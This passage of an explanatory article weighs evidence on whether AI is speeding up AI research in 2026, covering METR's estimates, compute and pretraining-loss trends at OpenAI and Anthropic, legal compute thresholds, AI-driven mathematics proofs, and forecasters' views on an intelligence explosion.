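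The third of these measures matters because extra computers can also explain faster progress. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the figure is below 50 percent. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

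If AI multiplies labour by four, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for research, progress becomes 2.9 times as fast, and AI accounts for only part of the gain. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power as its researchers became more productive, because they would have had more ideas to test.

Another possible explanation is a change in training methods. In late 2026, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace of progress had also roughly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI found a similar change across the industry, with the best score on its capability index growing almost twice as fast from April 2024. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused this speedup. It coincided with the first reasoning models, which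 developers trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same change later. This would explain the doubling without a feedback loop, but METR's researchers had seen evidence that nostalgebraist had not, and they still thought AI's help was the more likely cause.

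### Pretraining loss

Before a model learns to answer questions, its developer pretrains it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor has a loss of zero, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity".

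In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

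*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports losses including 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI averaged natural logarithms over tokens, the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. This gain may matter more than its size suggests, because much of the remaining loss could depend on hard parts of the text, such as working out what a program needs to do next.

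There are several reasons for caution. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspects the bend in the graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models if it didn't correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it can't by itself explain why loss fell so quickly afterwards.

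Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If that explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog. If AI is making the discoveries, loss could keep falling as fast or faster.

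General capability has not improved at as accelerated a pace as loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A METR research note from 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models benefit from writing more tokens, for instance when they reason at length before answering. A model that uses the extra tokens well could be as capable as one that predicts text better but gains less from thinking longer.

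### Algorithms, computing power and what outsiders can see

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised pretraining loss as a research tool but warned that it doesn't capture what models learn later from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out an example in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A regulator who looked only at loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

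Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that companies could respond by using more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. They could also make their loss look worse with little effect on sales, since customers don't pay for a low loss.

The losses of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026. According to 机器之心, three successive Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 0.250. Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so the two sets of numbers can't show which company is ahead.

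Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in AI capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Laws in California and New York use that number as a threshold for defining frontier models. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever crossing that threshold.

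Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, though its estimates are very uncertain. If it falls fivefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, but at this rate the model could fall below that too within two years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules.

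Benthall had hoped that outsiders could follow AI's progress by watching who bought chips and data. Outsiders can still watch a company's total purchases, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because companies need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But the size of one training run is now a much weaker indicator of the finished model's abilities. McCandlish added that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

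### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a test of how much warning people get when AI passes from useful to extraordinary. After AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, it took fourteen months to solve one of the best-known open problems in the subject. The steps came closer together after that:

- **September 2026:** OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that under a smooth outside force, the equations can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.
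- **October:** OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) says that the proof was in a form that a computer could check by the next day.
- **November:** The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The same month brought an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859.

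People could see well in advance, using public tools, that AI was getting better at mathematics. Anyone could compare new models on difficult problems and see scores on FrontierMath rise quickly. Specialists could also try AI on their own research. Buckmaster used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the company announced its Navier–Stokes result. He accuses OpenAI of adopting his method, which the company denies.

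People could not tell from the public tools how soon good performance on test problems would lead to solutions to famous ones. One reason is that someone using one copy of a model could not have seen what 10,000 agents could do together. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work. Companies also used unreleased models for some of the most important results. Mathematics did go through a visible gradual phase, but even people who followed it closely had little reason to expect a Millennium Prize solution that September.

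Other fields may not change as quickly. A proof-checking program can accept or reject each proof, so a developer can reward a model for millions of correct attempts without paying mathematicians to read them, and thousands of agents can discard their mistakes. But no program can check whether a company's reorganisation was wise or whether a law will work.

Only some AI research results are easy to check. They are in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April 2026. Some ideas from the contest, including a training method called Muon, have worked in much larger models. But METR cautions that agents may already have read about the ideas they use, and an improvement that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Testing this may take an expensive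 run lasting months.

Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries about training algorithms as early as 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. The NanoGPT records make this plausible for improvements that small experiments can test. OpenAI's figures suggest progress will be uneven, because its agents fail at three quarters of tasks involving the code that serves models, even though computers can test much of that code.

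### How forecasters read the evidence

Cotra calculates that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the acceleration would have to continue. A single doubling of the pace, like the one nostalgebraist describes, would make progress faster but would not produce an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic's three public Fable models of 2026 scored 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4 on the company's version of the capability index. The gains between them were nearly equal, at 4.7 and 4.8 points. These scores can't rule out acceleration, because the time between models also matters and nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same gain in ability as a point lower down. An unreleased November model scored 186.3, which fits either continued steady progress or the start of faster progress.

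AI's progress in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That would leave little time between AI that helps with research and AI that can lead it. His forecast depends on AI research being similar enough to mathematics for the same methods to work.

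The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which would give people more than a decade to learn from weaker systems. But he also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A law that took thirty months would come too late in that case, so governments have a reason to start early even under Erdil's forecast.

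Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

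Their argument, like Brooks's examples of slow adoption, applies better to hospitals, schools and government departments than to an AI company, whose researchers already use agents every day and can change their own procedures quickly.
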